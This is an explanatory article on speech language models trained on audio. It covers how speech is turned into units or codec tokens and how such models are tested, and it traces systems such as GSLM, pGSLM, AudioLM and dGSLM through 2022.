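# Speech language models trained on raw audio and how their abilities compare with those of text models

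## What a speech language model is and how it differs from a text model

A speech language model is a neural network trained to predict how a recording of speech continues. It is the spoken counterpart of the large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which is trained to predict how a written text continues. By learning to predict text, LLMs also pick up grammar, facts, some arithmetic, and the ability to do a new task after a few examples. It is much less clear how far these abilities depend on written training data, and whether they would also appear in a network trained only on recordings, with no transcripts and no dictionary.

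Children learn to talk before they can read, which suggests that a model could also learn language from speech alone. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, name children as the inspiration for this line of research. There is also a practical motive: such a model could work in languages that have no written form, as Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) point out in *GSLM2*, and it could keep features of pronunciation that spelling leaves out.

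### Predicting the next token

A text LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every entry on the list a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

During training, the model receives a penalty at each position equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand. Training gradually changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to reduce the total penalty over billions of tokens. To generate text, a program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again.

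Researchers can also use the same probabilities to test a model that cannot answer questions. They take a grammatical sentence and a slightly altered, ungrammatical version, and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one.

### Turning sound into something to predict

Text is already divided into symbols, and a typed word looks the same every time. A recording is a long list of measurements of a sound wave, 16,000 a second in a typical speech system, and no two utterances of a word produce the same list. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, that speech has no obvious division into tokens and that its words are mixed with everything else in the sound. So a speech language model usually sits between two other networks. An encoder turns the waveform into a shorter sequence, the language model predicts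 how that sequence continues, and a decoder turns the prediction back into sound. "Trained on raw audio" is therefore a slightly loose phrase, because what the language model can learn depends on what the encoder preserves.

Most speech-only models have used speech units. To get these, researchers first train an encoder to predict masked stretches of a recording from the surrounding sound. This is called self-supervised learning because it needs no human labels. The trained encoder turns each short slice of sound into a vector (a list of numbers), and slices containing similar speech sounds tend to get similar vectors. A clustering algorithm then sorts the vectors into a fixed number of numbered groups, and each slice's unit is the number of its group. Cuervo and Marxer used 500 groups and an encoder named HuBERT that produces 25 vectors a second. Many systems then merge consecutive repeats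 of the same unit, which shortens the sequence but loses information about how long each sound lasted.

A unit is close to a fragment of a phoneme, the smallest sound that distinguishes one word from another. Many papers call units "semantic tokens", but Arora and colleagues reject the name because units do not typically carry meaning. With too few groups, phonetic detail disappears, and with too many, the units start to encode who is speaking.

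Codec tokens come from audio compression. A neural codec is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the rebuilt sound matches the original. For each time step, the codec picks the closest entry in a first list of patterns (a codebook), then describes the remaining error with an entry from a second codebook, and so on, often through eight codebooks. Because the codec has to rebuild the sound, its tokens retain the speaker's identity and background noise. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) contrasts this with clustered units, which focus on linguistic content.

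*AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022) measured the trade-off between speech units and codec tokens. In a test of telling apart near-identical sounds, such as "bit" and "bet", across different speakers, units were wrong 7.6% of the time and codec tokens 28.7%. Codec tokens did better on a computed score of how closely the rebuilt audio resembles the original, with 3.3 against 1.1 for units. The gap was not simply due to the codec tokens' data rate, which was eight times higher in that comparison. At an equal 6,000 bits a second, units still scored only 1.4, against 3.9 for codec tokens.

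Borsos and colleagues trained a language model on codec tokens alone and had it continue four-second recordings. The continuations kept the speaker's voice and the acoustics of the recording, but what was said was often babble. AudioLM therefore predicts units first and codec tokens afterwards. Several newer codecs try to capture both content and sound in one set of tokens, so the division is less clear than it was in 2022, but it can still be sharp. Xiaomi's *MiMo-Audio* (2025) compared the voice in rebuilt English recordings with the original speaker's, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Xiaomi's own codec scored 0.85, while the tokenizer of another system, GLM-4-Voice, scored 0.12, so its rebuilt voices barely resembled the originals.

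The remaining option is to skip the labels and predict continuous vectors. Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, describe each moment by the energy in 80 frequency bands, 80 times a second. This loses very little of either the words or the voice, but it makes prediction harder. As *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) explains, a fixed list of labels turns the task into classification, in which the model chooses among, say, 500 options. Vectors offer no such list, but a model can still predict them, because predicting the next item doesn't require a fixed vocabulary. *Generative Audio Language Modeling with Continuous-valued Tokens and Masked Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes this point and adds a small network that produces each new vector by removing noise from a random one. Ramapuram and colleagues, who generate whole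 stretches of speech by removing noise, found that the exact probability of a recording took too much computation to calculate. They therefore couldn't use the test with paired sentences and instead compared the statistics of generated and real speech.

### One sentence, five lengths

A sentence becomes a much longer sequence when it is represented as audio instead of text. At a fairly relaxed reading pace, a 25-word sentence lasts about ten seconds. Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning*, counted 3.32 text tokens per second across a large collection of read English speech, which gives about 33 tokens for this sentence. Ramapuram and colleagues' rule of thumb of four tokens for every three words gives the same number.

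| Form | Rate per second | Length of the sentence | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | about 3.3 | about 33 | the words |
| Speech units | 25 | 250, before merging repeats | speech sounds, little of the voice |
| Codec tokens | 25 frames × 8 | 2,000 | words, voice, tone, background |
| Continuous vectors | 80 | 800 vectors of 80 numbers | nearly everything |
| Waveform | 16,000 | 160,000 measurements | everything recorded |

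The codec row uses MiMo-Audio's settings, but token rates vary a lot between codecs. According to *RetroThinker* (2026), the codec in Moshi, a conversational system that can listen and speak at the same time, produces eight tokens every 80 milliseconds. At that rate, the same sentence would take 1,000 tokens.

The standard network, the transformer, compares each position in a sequence with the others, so the computation this step requires grows with the square of the sequence's length. For our sentence, 250 units require about 57 times as many comparisons as 33 text tokens, and 2,000 codec tokens require more than 3,600 times as many. Speech also fills the context sooner. Cuervo and Marxer's models could take in 2,050 units at once, or roughly a dozen spoken sentences. The same number of text tokens would cover about ten minutes of speech at Ye and colleagues' rate.

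Engineers can work around some of this. MiMo-Audio, for example, packs four frames into one position before the main network processes them, which shortens our sentence to about 63 positions. Using fewer tokens per second is harder, because each token then has to carry more information. When Ye and colleagues lowered the token rate using a vocabulary of 4,096 labels, word recognition errors rose sharply below 12.5 tokens a second, which is still almost four times the rate of text.

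### What the models learned from

In their survey, Arora and colleagues group spoken language models by the probability distribution they learn. A "pure" speech model learns the distribution of speech itself, written p(speech). The standard example is GSLM, the 2021 system that opened the field, and AudioLM is another. A speech-text model learns the joint distribution of text and speech, p(text, speech). SpiRit-LM trains on sequences that switch between written and spoken tokens, while Moshi generates a running text of its own words alongside the audio. A third family, which includes SALMONN, adds a speech encoder to an existing text model. These models learn p(text | speech, text), so they take in speech, sometimes with a written instruction, and answer in text. Arora and colleagues count them as spoken language models even though they never predict speech.

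Models labelled "pure speech" or "speech-only" may still have learned from text. The survey classes TWIST as a pure speech model, but its developers started with a text LLM and continued training it on speech. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (Chou, Zhou and Livescu, 2026) compares "speech-only" models with speech-text models, all of which start from the weights of a text model. This design suits the paper's aim of isolating the effect of adding a text stream, but it means that the "speech-only" models were trained extensively on English text before they were trained on any speech. Text can also influence a model through its encoder, as in GLM-4-Voice, which takes its speech tokens from a network trained to transcribe speech.

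A strictly speech-only model is trained without text, and no text was used to train its encoder or any weights it started from. Only such a model is clear evidence of what can be learned from sound alone, because a model exposed to text at any of these stages may have learned its grammar from the text.

All of these differ from the older pipeline, or "cascade", in which speech recognition turns the user's words into text, a text LLM writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. The cascade keeps the full reasoning ability of the text LLM, and Arora and colleagues call it a strong baseline for many tasks. Its weakness is the transcript, which leaves out the pitch, rhythm and stress (together, the prosody) that would show whether a speaker who said "Great job" was sincere or sarcastic. Recognition errors also carry over into the later steps, and running three systems in turn causes delay.

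### The abilities in question

In-context learning means performing a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. With a text LLM, a user might write three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and the model supplies the French. Xiaomi's developers built a spoken version. The prompt contains pairs of recordings in which speakers A and B say the same sentence, followed by a new sentence from speaker A. The model has to work out from the pairs, without being told, that it should produce the new sentence in B's voice.

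*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Performance stays near chance as models grow and then climbs well above it. In the paper's survey of text models, GPT-3 could barely add three-digit numbers until it reached 13 billion parameters. Xiaomi's developers report that their speech model, MiMo-Audio, could barely translate speech into speech from examples until it had trained on about 0.7 trillion tokens, when its score rose steeply. However, they followed one model through training, while Wei and colleagues compared separate models of different sizes. MiMo-Audio also started from a text LLM and kept training on text, so its jump doesn't show what training on speech alone would have done. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some researchers attribute such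 jumps to the choice of metric.

Context-sensitive behaviour is a more modest ability, in which the output adapts to features of the preceding audio, such as voice, emotion, speed or timing. Given three seconds of speech from someone absent from its training data, AudioLM continues in that person's voice, with similar prosody and the same room echo. It does this without examples that demonstrate a task, because the speaker rarely changes partway through a recording and continuing in the same voice is therefore a good prediction. A model that works only on speech units would struggle to do this, however large it was, because its input contains so little information about the voice.

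There are decent reasons to doubt that speech models will gain the more demanding abilities of text models from sound alone. Ramapuram and colleagues point to the low density of information in speech, the variation between speakers and recordings, and the lack of a spoken equivalent of Wikipedia. They put the linguistic level of speech-only models, on the usual tests, at that of a three- or four-year-old. Higuchi and colleagues cite estimates that such models can need up to 10,000 times as much training data as text models for comparable results, though their own system reduces that gap by a factor of about 100 on tests of vocabulary, grammar and story coherence. In a small model, it is hard to tell a shortage of data from a limit on what can be learned from sound, which is why much of the research since 2021 has gone into larger models and better speech units.

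## 2021: Learning words and grammar from sound alone

The first working speech-only model was Generative Spoken Language Modeling (GSLM), from Facebook AI Research, now part of Meta. *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio* (Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) describes its encoder, language model and decoder, all trained without transcripts. Earlier researchers had also learned discrete codes from speech, but Lakhotia and colleagues thought that work had never got past the demo stage, largely because there was no good way to compare systems. Much of their paper is therefore about how to evaluate them.

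Researchers drew their main inspiration from infants, who learn to talk without text. They also had a practical reason, since most of the world's languages lack large collections of text, and some, such as Igbo, Swiss German and dialectal Arabic, don't even have a widely used standard spelling. Meta AI's *Textless NLP* (2021), the public announcement of GSLM, adds a third motive, that speech carries irony, anger, hesitation and laughter that writing mostly leaves out. Meta AI therefore thought training on sound might eventually work better than training on text, even in English. It also hoped such models would help psychologists predict how differences in what infants hear affect their learning.

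GSLM fell far short of these goals. It was trained on about 6,000 hours of English audiobooks, and its units discarded most of the intonation. Researchers could still use it to test whether a network can learn words and grammar from recordings.

### How the encoder learns without labels

Lakhotia and colleagues used existing encoders without retraining them, and HuBERT gave the best results overall. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021, *HuBERT*) trained this network to fill in gaps in recordings. Its first layers reduce the 16,000 measurements in each second of audio to 50 vectors, one for each 20-millisecond frame. During training, a program picks 8% of the frames at random and masks ten frames (a fifth of a second) starting from each. The masked stretches can overlap, and on average they cover a little over half of the recording. A transformer then uses the remaining frames on both sides of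 each gap to predict a label for every masked frame.

There are no transcripts to supply the labels, so Hsu and colleagues started with very crude ones made from the audio itself. They described each frame by 39 numbers that summarise its mix of frequencies and how that mix is changing, then used k-means to sort the frames into 100 groups. K-means treats each frame's 39 numbers as a point and places 100 centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Each frame's label is the number of its group.

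Once the network had learned to predict these labels, Hsu and colleagues took the vectors from the sixth of its twelve layers, ran k-means again with 500 groups, and trained a second time on the new labels. The new labels were much better because the network had by then learned more about speech than the 39 numbers could represent.

HuBERT's training penalty counts only the masked frames:

L = − Σ ln P(zₜ | the recording with gaps), summed over the masked frames t

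Here zₜ is the label of frame t. If the penalty covered only the visible frames, the network could do well by imitating k-means, mistakes included. To test this, Hsu and colleagues used the crude labels to train one network with the penalty on only the masked frames and another with it on only the visible frames, then fine-tuned both for speech recognition. On a set of difficult recordings, the first got 17.9% of words wrong and the second got 96.4% wrong. The network can't imitate k-means on a masked frame because the sound is hidden, so it has to recognise the surrounding sounds and learn which sounds tend to follow one another. Hsu and colleagues therefore argue that it matters more for the labels to be consistent than correct.

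### Why the clusters resemble phonemes

A gap of a fifth of a second can hide two or three phonemes. Knowing the surrounding phonemes helps a great deal in guessing the missing ones, which is probably why the network comes to give similar vectors to similar speech sounds, even from different speakers. To measure this, Hsu and colleagues calculated how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the current phoneme. Using 100 clusters of the crude features reduced it by about 25%. Using clusters of HuBERT's sixth layer after the first round of training reduced it by about 57% with 100 clusters and 69% with 500.

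That still leaves a lot of uncertainty, and the units are only fragments of phonemes. *Spirit LM* (2024), which uses a later version of HuBERT with 500 clusters, turns a recording of the word "stop" into 17 units, even after removing repeats, though the word has only four phonemes. The first and last units are the same and probably represent silence.

According to Meta AI, the units preserve contrasts such as "pa" versus "ba" but carry little information about the speaker or microphone. This is useful for learning words, since a word should be encoded in roughly the same way whoever says it. But the units also lose most of the intonation and rhythm, so a question and a statement made of the same words can turn into nearly the same sequence.

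### From units back to speech

With HuBERT as its encoder, GSLM takes a vector of 768 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of speech and replaces it with a unit, the number of the nearest k-means centre. It then deletes consecutive repeats, so 7 7 40 40 40 93 40, for example, becomes 7 40 93 40. Deleting repeats improved Lakhotia and colleagues' results in early experiments, probably because it let more speech fit into the language model's window of 3,072 units.

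The language model is an ordinary transformer with 12 layers and about 100 million parameters. Its input has no spaces or punctuation to show where words start or end, so it can learn words only from which units tend to occur together.

Lakhotia and colleagues adapted Tacotron 2, a network normally used to read text aloud, as the decoder. It converts units into a spectrogram, a map of the energy at each frequency over time. A second network, WaveGlow, then converts the spectrogram into a waveform. Deleting repeated units removes the timing, so Tacotron 2 has to predict how long each sound should last. They trained it on recordings of a single speaker, so GSLM always produces speech in the same voice, whoever recorded the prompt.

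When a program generates speech by drawing units from the model's predictions, a setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Raising the temperature therefore shifts probability from the most likely units to rarer ones.

Lakhotia and colleagues published speech-recogniser transcripts of samples generated at several temperatures. At a temperature of 0.3, the model repeated phrases over and over, as in "the property the property the property". At 0.7, it often produced garbled versions of the announcement that opens LibriVox audiobooks, which must have appeared thousands of times in its training data. At 1.0, it produced passages like "a curiosity and impetuosity of the world a war soon acquired", in which most neighbouring words fit together but the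 whole means nothing. By 1.5, some of the output was no longer words.

GSLM could also continue a recording. Meta AI cut one off mid-word, after "begins to explain the dark pow", and the model continued with "power of the magical blackness". It completed the word correctly and matched the mood of the sentence for a while before it started repeating itself.

### Three encoders and three sizes of vocabulary

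Lakhotia and colleagues compared HuBERT with two other encoders, both of which learn by telling the right answer from wrong ones. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) predicts upcoming vectors from past ones and learns to distinguish the true future vectors from those taken from elsewhere. wav2vec 2.0 masks stretches of a recording, as HuBERT does, but learns to identify the missing piece among decoys. Lakhotia and colleagues tested all three encoders with 50, 100 and 200 units.

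The researchers tested the units in several ways. In one, they turned speech into units and straight back into sound, without the language model, and asked people to write down what they heard. In another, the language model continued three-second prompts, and people rated from 1 to 5 how natural the result was in grammar and meaning. At least 15 people rated each sample. The researchers also measured how often the language model scored an invented word as more likely than a real one.

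| Encoder | Units | Characters listeners got wrong | Rating of continuations | Invented word preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC | 50 | 19.9% | 3.61 | 32.2% |
| CPC | 100 | 14.7% | 3.65 | 31.7% |
| CPC | 200 | 14.3% | 3.67 | 37.4% |
| HuBERT | 50 | 13.1% | 3.00 | 32.9% |
| HuBERT | 100 | 11.4% | 3.53 | 31.3% |
| HuBERT | 200 | 10.8% | 4.32 | 36.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 50 | 54.9% | 1.91 | 51.9% |
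| wav2vec 2.0 | 100 | 28.1% | 1.92 | 50.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 200 | 15.3% | 3.04 | 44.7% |

More units always made the rebuilt speech easier to understand. With 200 HuBERT units, listeners made about as many errors as they did with speech synthesised from the original text (10.7%). But for CPC and HuBERT, the language model was better at recognising words with 100 units than with 200. Lakhotia and colleagues attribute this to the larger set of units recording phonetic details that make no difference to the word. The same word then appears in more versions, and the language model has fewer examples of each.

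HuBERT did well despite having learned from only 960 hours of speech, compared with 6,000 for CPC and 60,000 for wav2vec 2.0. Lakhotia and colleagues declined to say which encoder was best, because the encoders also differed in size and design and hadn't been tuned for this task.

HuBERT received a rating of 4.32, and a comparison system that learned from machine transcripts of the same kind of speech received 4.38. The margin of error was about 0.6, so these ratings don't establish that the two systems were nearly equal.

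Lakhotia and colleagues also evaluated the output automatically, by transcribing it and using a separate text model to compute its perplexity, a score that is lower when text is more predictable. With both systems set to produce equally varied output, the HuBERT system scored 262 and the comparison system 163. The researchers suspected that listeners could not fully separate how sensible a clip was from how clearly it was spoken.

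### Testing with pairs

Perplexity on the units can't be used to compare models with different numbers of units, because guessing one of 50 units is easier than guessing one of 200. Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2020), in *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021*, avoided this problem by using recordings in the kind of paired test described earlier. The scores are comparable whatever units a model uses, and random guessing is right half the time. The tests accompanied an open contest to learn a language model from audio alone. Dunbar, Bernard and colleagues (2021) reported eight entries from four groups in *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2021*.

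The vocabulary test, sWuggy, pairs a real word with an invented one, such as "brick" and "blick". Both sound like possible English words, so a model must have learned the real word to tell them apart. Nguyen and colleagues chose the pairs so that counting common sounds or pairs of sounds would give a score close to 50%. Synthetic voices read all the items.

The grammar test, sBLIMP, works the same way with pairs of sentences, such as "dogs eat meat" and "dogs eats meat". It covers 63 types of grammatical contrast. The designers again balanced the pairs so that common word sequences would not reveal which sentence was correct.

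*Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2023) later added two story tests, made by having a synthetic voice read StoryCloze, a written collection of five-sentence everyday stories. The model receives the first four sentences with two possible endings, one of them wrong. In the easier version, Topic StoryCloze, the wrong ending comes from a different story. In an invented example, a story about Anna baking a cake for her brother's birthday might end with "Her brother loved the cake" or "The mechanic fixed the brakes". In the harder version, Spoken StoryCloze, the wrong ending is on topic but doesn't make sense, such as "Anna had never heard of cake". People scored 90.2% on the easier version and 79.9% on the harder one.

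### How a pair is scored

Because the probability of a recording is a product, each additional unit makes it smaller. To avoid penalising the longer recording, researchers usually take the logarithm and divide by the number of units, T:

score = (1/T) × Σ ln P(qₜ | q₁, …, qₜ₋₁)

Suppose that "brick" becomes five units and "blick" four, and that a model gives them these made-up probabilities:

| Item | Probability of each unit | Product | Total log-probability | Average per unit |
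|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brick" | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.008 | −4.83 | −0.97 |
| "blick" | 0.2, 0.25, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.010 | −4.61 | −1.15 |

Total probability is higher for "blick", the wrong answer, while the average per unit is higher for "brick", the right one. The model gave "blick" a lower probability at the second unit, where the two words diverge, but "brick" has one more unit, which brings its total below that of "blick".

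Averaging has since become the convention, and *A Variational Framework for Improving Naturalness in Generative Spoken Language Models* (2025) follows Borsos and colleagues in using it. Averaging isn't always fairer, because a long run of easily predicted units can raise the average of a bad item.

### What GSLM's scores mean

GSLM's scores in later comparisons come from *Spirit LM*, whose developers reran the tests and reported both ways of scoring. A useful comparison is Higuchi and colleagues' text model, which was trained on transcripts of 6,000 hours of audiobooks and is about three times GSLM's size.

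| Model and scoring | sWuggy | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM, total log-probability | 65.4 | 57.2 | 56.3 |
| GSLM, average per unit (usual figures) | 64.8 | 54.2 | 66.6 |
| Text model, 6,000 hours of transcripts | 79.5 | 66.8 | 84.8 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Some papers instead report GSLM's original results, 68.7 on sWuggy and 57.1 on sBLIMP. The original sWuggy figure covers only words that occur in LibriSpeech, a standard audiobook collection, while *Spirit LM* also includes rarer words.

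If a model reliably got a share k of the pairs right and chose at random on the rest, it would score k + (1 − k)/2. By this formula, GSLM's usual scores correspond to reliably getting about 30% of the word pairs, 8% of the grammar pairs and 33% of the story pairs right. Real models' answers don't divide so neatly into reliable and random, but the estimate shows how little the grammar score of 54.2 improves on chance. GSLM had probably learned a little grammar, because even the smaller of the two sBLIMP sets has 6,300 pairs, and random choices would rarely score more than about a point away from 50. Lakhotia and colleagues left sBLIMP out of their main measures because the results were so close to chance.

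The text model's score of 66.8 suggests that 6,000 hours of audiobooks may not contain enough language to teach a model of this kind much more grammar, even in written form. So the gap between GSLM's score and 100 overstates what it lost by learning from sound.

The evidence for words is stronger, since the sWuggy score is about 65 under either scoring method. The story result is less reliable. It falls by ten points when the scores are not averaged, and a model can often reject an ending from another story because the ending's vocabulary is off topic. On the harder Spoken StoryCloze, where this cue doesn't help, GSLM scored only 53.3.

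### What seemed to hold the models back

Lakhotia and colleagues expected more data to help, as it had with text, but didn't think it would be enough, because they had borrowed their language model and decoder from text applications. Speech carries information that text lacks, including emotion, background noise and the speaker's identity. Some of the same researchers soon added pitch and duration to the units, and others applied the method to dialogue. Training GSLM required no text, but evaluating it and choosing between versions required a speech recogniser, a text model and pronunciation dictionaries, which was a problem for the original aim of serving unwritten languages. Lakhotia and colleagues hoped to tune the method on well-documented languages and then apply it unchanged to the others.

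The quality of the units was another possible cause, and results from Nguyen and colleagues help to separate its effect from that of sequence length. They trained similar models on the same 960 hours of speech in three forms. With units from CPC, the model scored 75.6 on sWuggy and 56.1 on sBLIMP. Replacing the units with the correct phoneme for each short frame made the labels accurate but kept the sequences long, and the scores rose to 92.2 and 63.7. Writing each phoneme once, instead of repeating it for every frame, made the sequences much shorter and raised the scores to 97.9 and 66.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from accurate labels. These models scored higher than GSLM partly because they could use the context on both sides of a gap, which also makes them poorly suited to generating speech.

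Clustering caused some of the errors. Before clustering, Nguyen and colleagues' better CPC encoder confused similar sounds from different speakers 4.2% of the time on clean recordings. After k-means grouped its vectors into 50 units, the error rate rose to 8.3%.

The length of unit sequences was still a concern two years later. *Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models* estimates that an average spoken word takes up 12 to 25 units before repeats are removed, so a model has to link units hundreds of positions apart to connect one sentence with the next. The paper describes the lack of semantic understanding as the biggest limitation of speech language models in general. In 2026, Higuchi and colleagues still blamed the units, which they said had limited linguistic quality and had to carry everything from phonetic detail to meaning in a single sequence.

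## 2022: Continuing a voice and taking turns in conversation

GSLM could not match the voice or intonation of a prompt because its units had lost most of the information about them. Over the next year or so, researchers at Meta and Google built models that restored some of this information. These were among the first models that learned without text and could adapt to the voice, melody and timing of the recording they continued.

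### Adding pitch and duration

The most direct fix was to measure the missing features and give them to the model. In *Text-Free Prosody-Aware Generative Spoken Language Modeling*, Kharitonov, Lee and colleagues (2021) kept GSLM's HuBERT units but labeled each one with its length in 20-millisecond frames and its average pitch. They called the model pGSLM, for prosody-aware GSLM.

Raw pitch depends heavily on who is speaking, so they subtracted each speaker's average on a logarithmic scale:

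relative pitch = ln f − (the speaker's average of ln f)

Here f is the pitch in hertz. A speaker who averages 100 Hz and rises to 110 Hz gets a value of 0.095, and so does one who averages 200 Hz and rises to 220 Hz. The researchers did not rescale speakers to the same pitch range, because a wide range is part of what makes speech expressive.

The researchers first had the model predict pitch as a single number, with a penalty equal to the size of the error. If a phrase could equally well end on a rise or a fall, the safest prediction lies somewhere in between, and the resulting speech sounded flat. In another version, they divided pitch into 32 bins, so that the model could give a high probability to both the rise and the fall and then sample one of them. They also delayed the prediction of each unit's pitch and duration by one step, so that the model could base the prediction on the unit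 itself.

To test whether pGSLM picked up a speaker's intonation, Kharitonov and colleagues gave it three-second prompts from audiobooks and compared the average pitch of each prompt with that of its continuation. The correlation was 0.52 in real recordings, 0.09 for a model with no prosody in its input, and 0.49 when prosody was added. These figures are for the single-number version, whose pitch varied only about half as much as a real reader's. The pitch of the version with bins varied almost as much as in real speech, but its correlation was 0.32, about the same as that of real recordings after binning. The test was easier than free generation because the model was given the true units and durations of the continuation and only had to predict the pitch.

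Prosody helped the model predict the units too. The average penalty fell from 1.52 to 1.34, which means the typical probability of the correct next unit rose from about 22% to 26%. The gain was smaller when the researchers replaced the units with true phonemes. So intonation and timing contain clues to what comes next, though some may have little to do with meaning. For instance, the length of one sound may help predict the next.

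### Continuing a stranger's voice

pGSLM's language model had no direct information about the speaker's normal pitch, and its decoder took the voice from a separate setting. AudioLM, which Google researchers released in September 2022, gets the voice from codec tokens. A model trained on codec tokens alone had babbled, so Borsos and colleagues divided the work between three transformers of about 300 million parameters each, and trained them on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks.

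The first transformer continues the sequence of speech units, which settles the words. The second turns those units into coarse codec tokens, taken from the first four of the codec's twelve codebooks, which hold most of the information about the voice and the room. The third adds the remaining eight codebooks, which remove the artefacts of compression. The codec's decoder then produces the sound. For a three-second prompt and a seven-second continuation, the work divides as follows:

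| Stage | What it predicts | Tokens per second | Tokens added in seven seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speech units | 25 | 175, before merging repeats |
| 2 | Coarse codec tokens | 200 | 1,400 |
| 3 | Fine codec tokens | 400 | 2,800 |

The second stage is where the voice carries over. Its input includes the coarse codec tokens of the prompt, so it can continue a pattern that is already there. The first stage has no access to the codec tokens, because the design assumes that they add nothing to the choice of the next unit:

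P(next unit | past units and codec tokens) ≈ P(next unit | past units)

This keeps the sequences short. It also means that a feature of the prompt can influence AudioLM's choice of words only if the units capture it. They do capture some prosody. When Borsos and colleagues generated several versions of a recording from the same units, the voice and room acoustics changed a great deal, but the rhythm and intonation, judged by ear, changed only slightly.

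They confirmed the division with a classifier that could recognise 291 speakers. When AudioLM was given only the units from a recording, it repeated the words fairly accurately, but the classifier matched its output to the original speaker just 3.2% of the time. Adding the codec tokens from a three-second prompt raised this to 92.6%, even though none of these speakers appeared in AudioLM's training data.

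In the listening test, ten people judged 100 ten-second clips. Half were real recordings, and half were recordings continued by AudioLM after the first three seconds. The raters knew that the first three seconds were always real and had to decide whether the rest was real or generated. They were right in 51.2% of 1,000 judgements, which is not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.23). The researchers had passed the real clips through the same codec, so raters could not use compression to tell them apart from the generated ones.

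This is strong evidence about the sound of the voice but weaker evidence about the language, because seven seconds of reading is only about 17 words, which gives a story little time to become incoherent. A simple classifier could still tell AudioLM's continuations from real speech 98.6% of the time. Borsos and colleagues built that classifier because they worried that people would use such models to impersonate others or fool voice identification.

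AudioLM also outscored GSLM on the paired tests, by 71.5 to 64.8 on sWuggy and 64.7 to 54.2 on sBLIMP. It had ten times as much training speech and a different encoder. The codec tokens can't explain the improvement because they aren't used in these scores. When the same design was retrained on piano recordings, listeners preferred its continuations in 83.3% of comparisons with a model that used only codec tokens.

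### Two speakers at once

People in conversation constantly have to decide when to speak, which the single reader of an audiobook never does. Silence doesn't reliably show that a speaker has finished, because pauses within one person's turn are on average longer than the gaps between speakers. A voice assistant that waits for a long enough silence will therefore be slow and will still sometimes interrupt.

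In *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling*, Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues (2022) tried to teach a model, dGSLM, this timing from recordings. The recordings came from the Fisher collection, which contains 2,000 hours of casual English telephone calls with each speaker on a separate channel. They trained a new HuBERT encoder on the calls, with 500 units so that it could also represent sounds such as laughter. The language model learned from raw, unsegmented calls. They used transcripts only to locate stretches of speech for training the encoder and decoder.

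The model consists of two transformers with identical weights, one for each channel. Each processes its own speaker's past units, and the top four of its six layers also draw on the other transformer's internal vectors through cross-attention. At every 20-millisecond step, the model can therefore use about the last two minutes of both speakers' conversation to predict what each will do next, including staying silent.

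Merging repeated units, as GSLM did, would have destroyed the alignment between the channels. But without merging, most predictions are trivial, because the next unit is usually the same as the current one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore applied the training penalty only where a unit changes, and had the model predict separately how long the new unit would last. The model then predicted 54% of these changes correctly, up from 36%.

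In tests, dGSLM received 30 seconds of a real call and generated both sides for another 90 seconds. The researchers compared the results with the callers' actual conversation and with the output of a cascade of speech recognition, a small text model trained on the same calls, and speech synthesis.

| Per minute, unless stated | dGSLM | Cascade | Real callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps | 10.9 | 0 | 6.5 |
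| Pauses within a turn | 5.4 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Gaps between speakers | 7.2 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| Laughs | 3.62 | 0 | 3.60 |
| Words | 212 | 217 | 181 |
| Fillers such as "um", per 100 words | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.3 |

dGSLM's speakers talked faster and overlapped more than these callers did. The average for the whole training set, however, was 10 overlaps a minute, so the model may have been falling back on what was typical. The near-perfect figure for laughter is probably partly luck, since other versions of the model produced anywhere from 1.9 to 7.1 laughs a minute. A better sign is that dGSLM reproduced the pattern of longer pauses and shorter gaps. Dividing total silence by the number of silences gives about 0.67 seconds per pause and 0.40 per gap, compared with 0.79 and 0.59 for the real callers.

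The continuation tended to have more overlap or silence when the prompt had a lot of it. The model needed the link between its two copies for good timing. Without it, gaps between speakers added up to 10.7 seconds a minute, compared with 4.4 in the real calls.

Backchannels, the short "yeah" or "mm-hm" that shows someone is listening, are harder to assess. Nguyen and colleagues heard them in the samples but did not count them separately, because telling a backchannel from an interruption requires some analysis of the language. They appear in the table only as overlaps.

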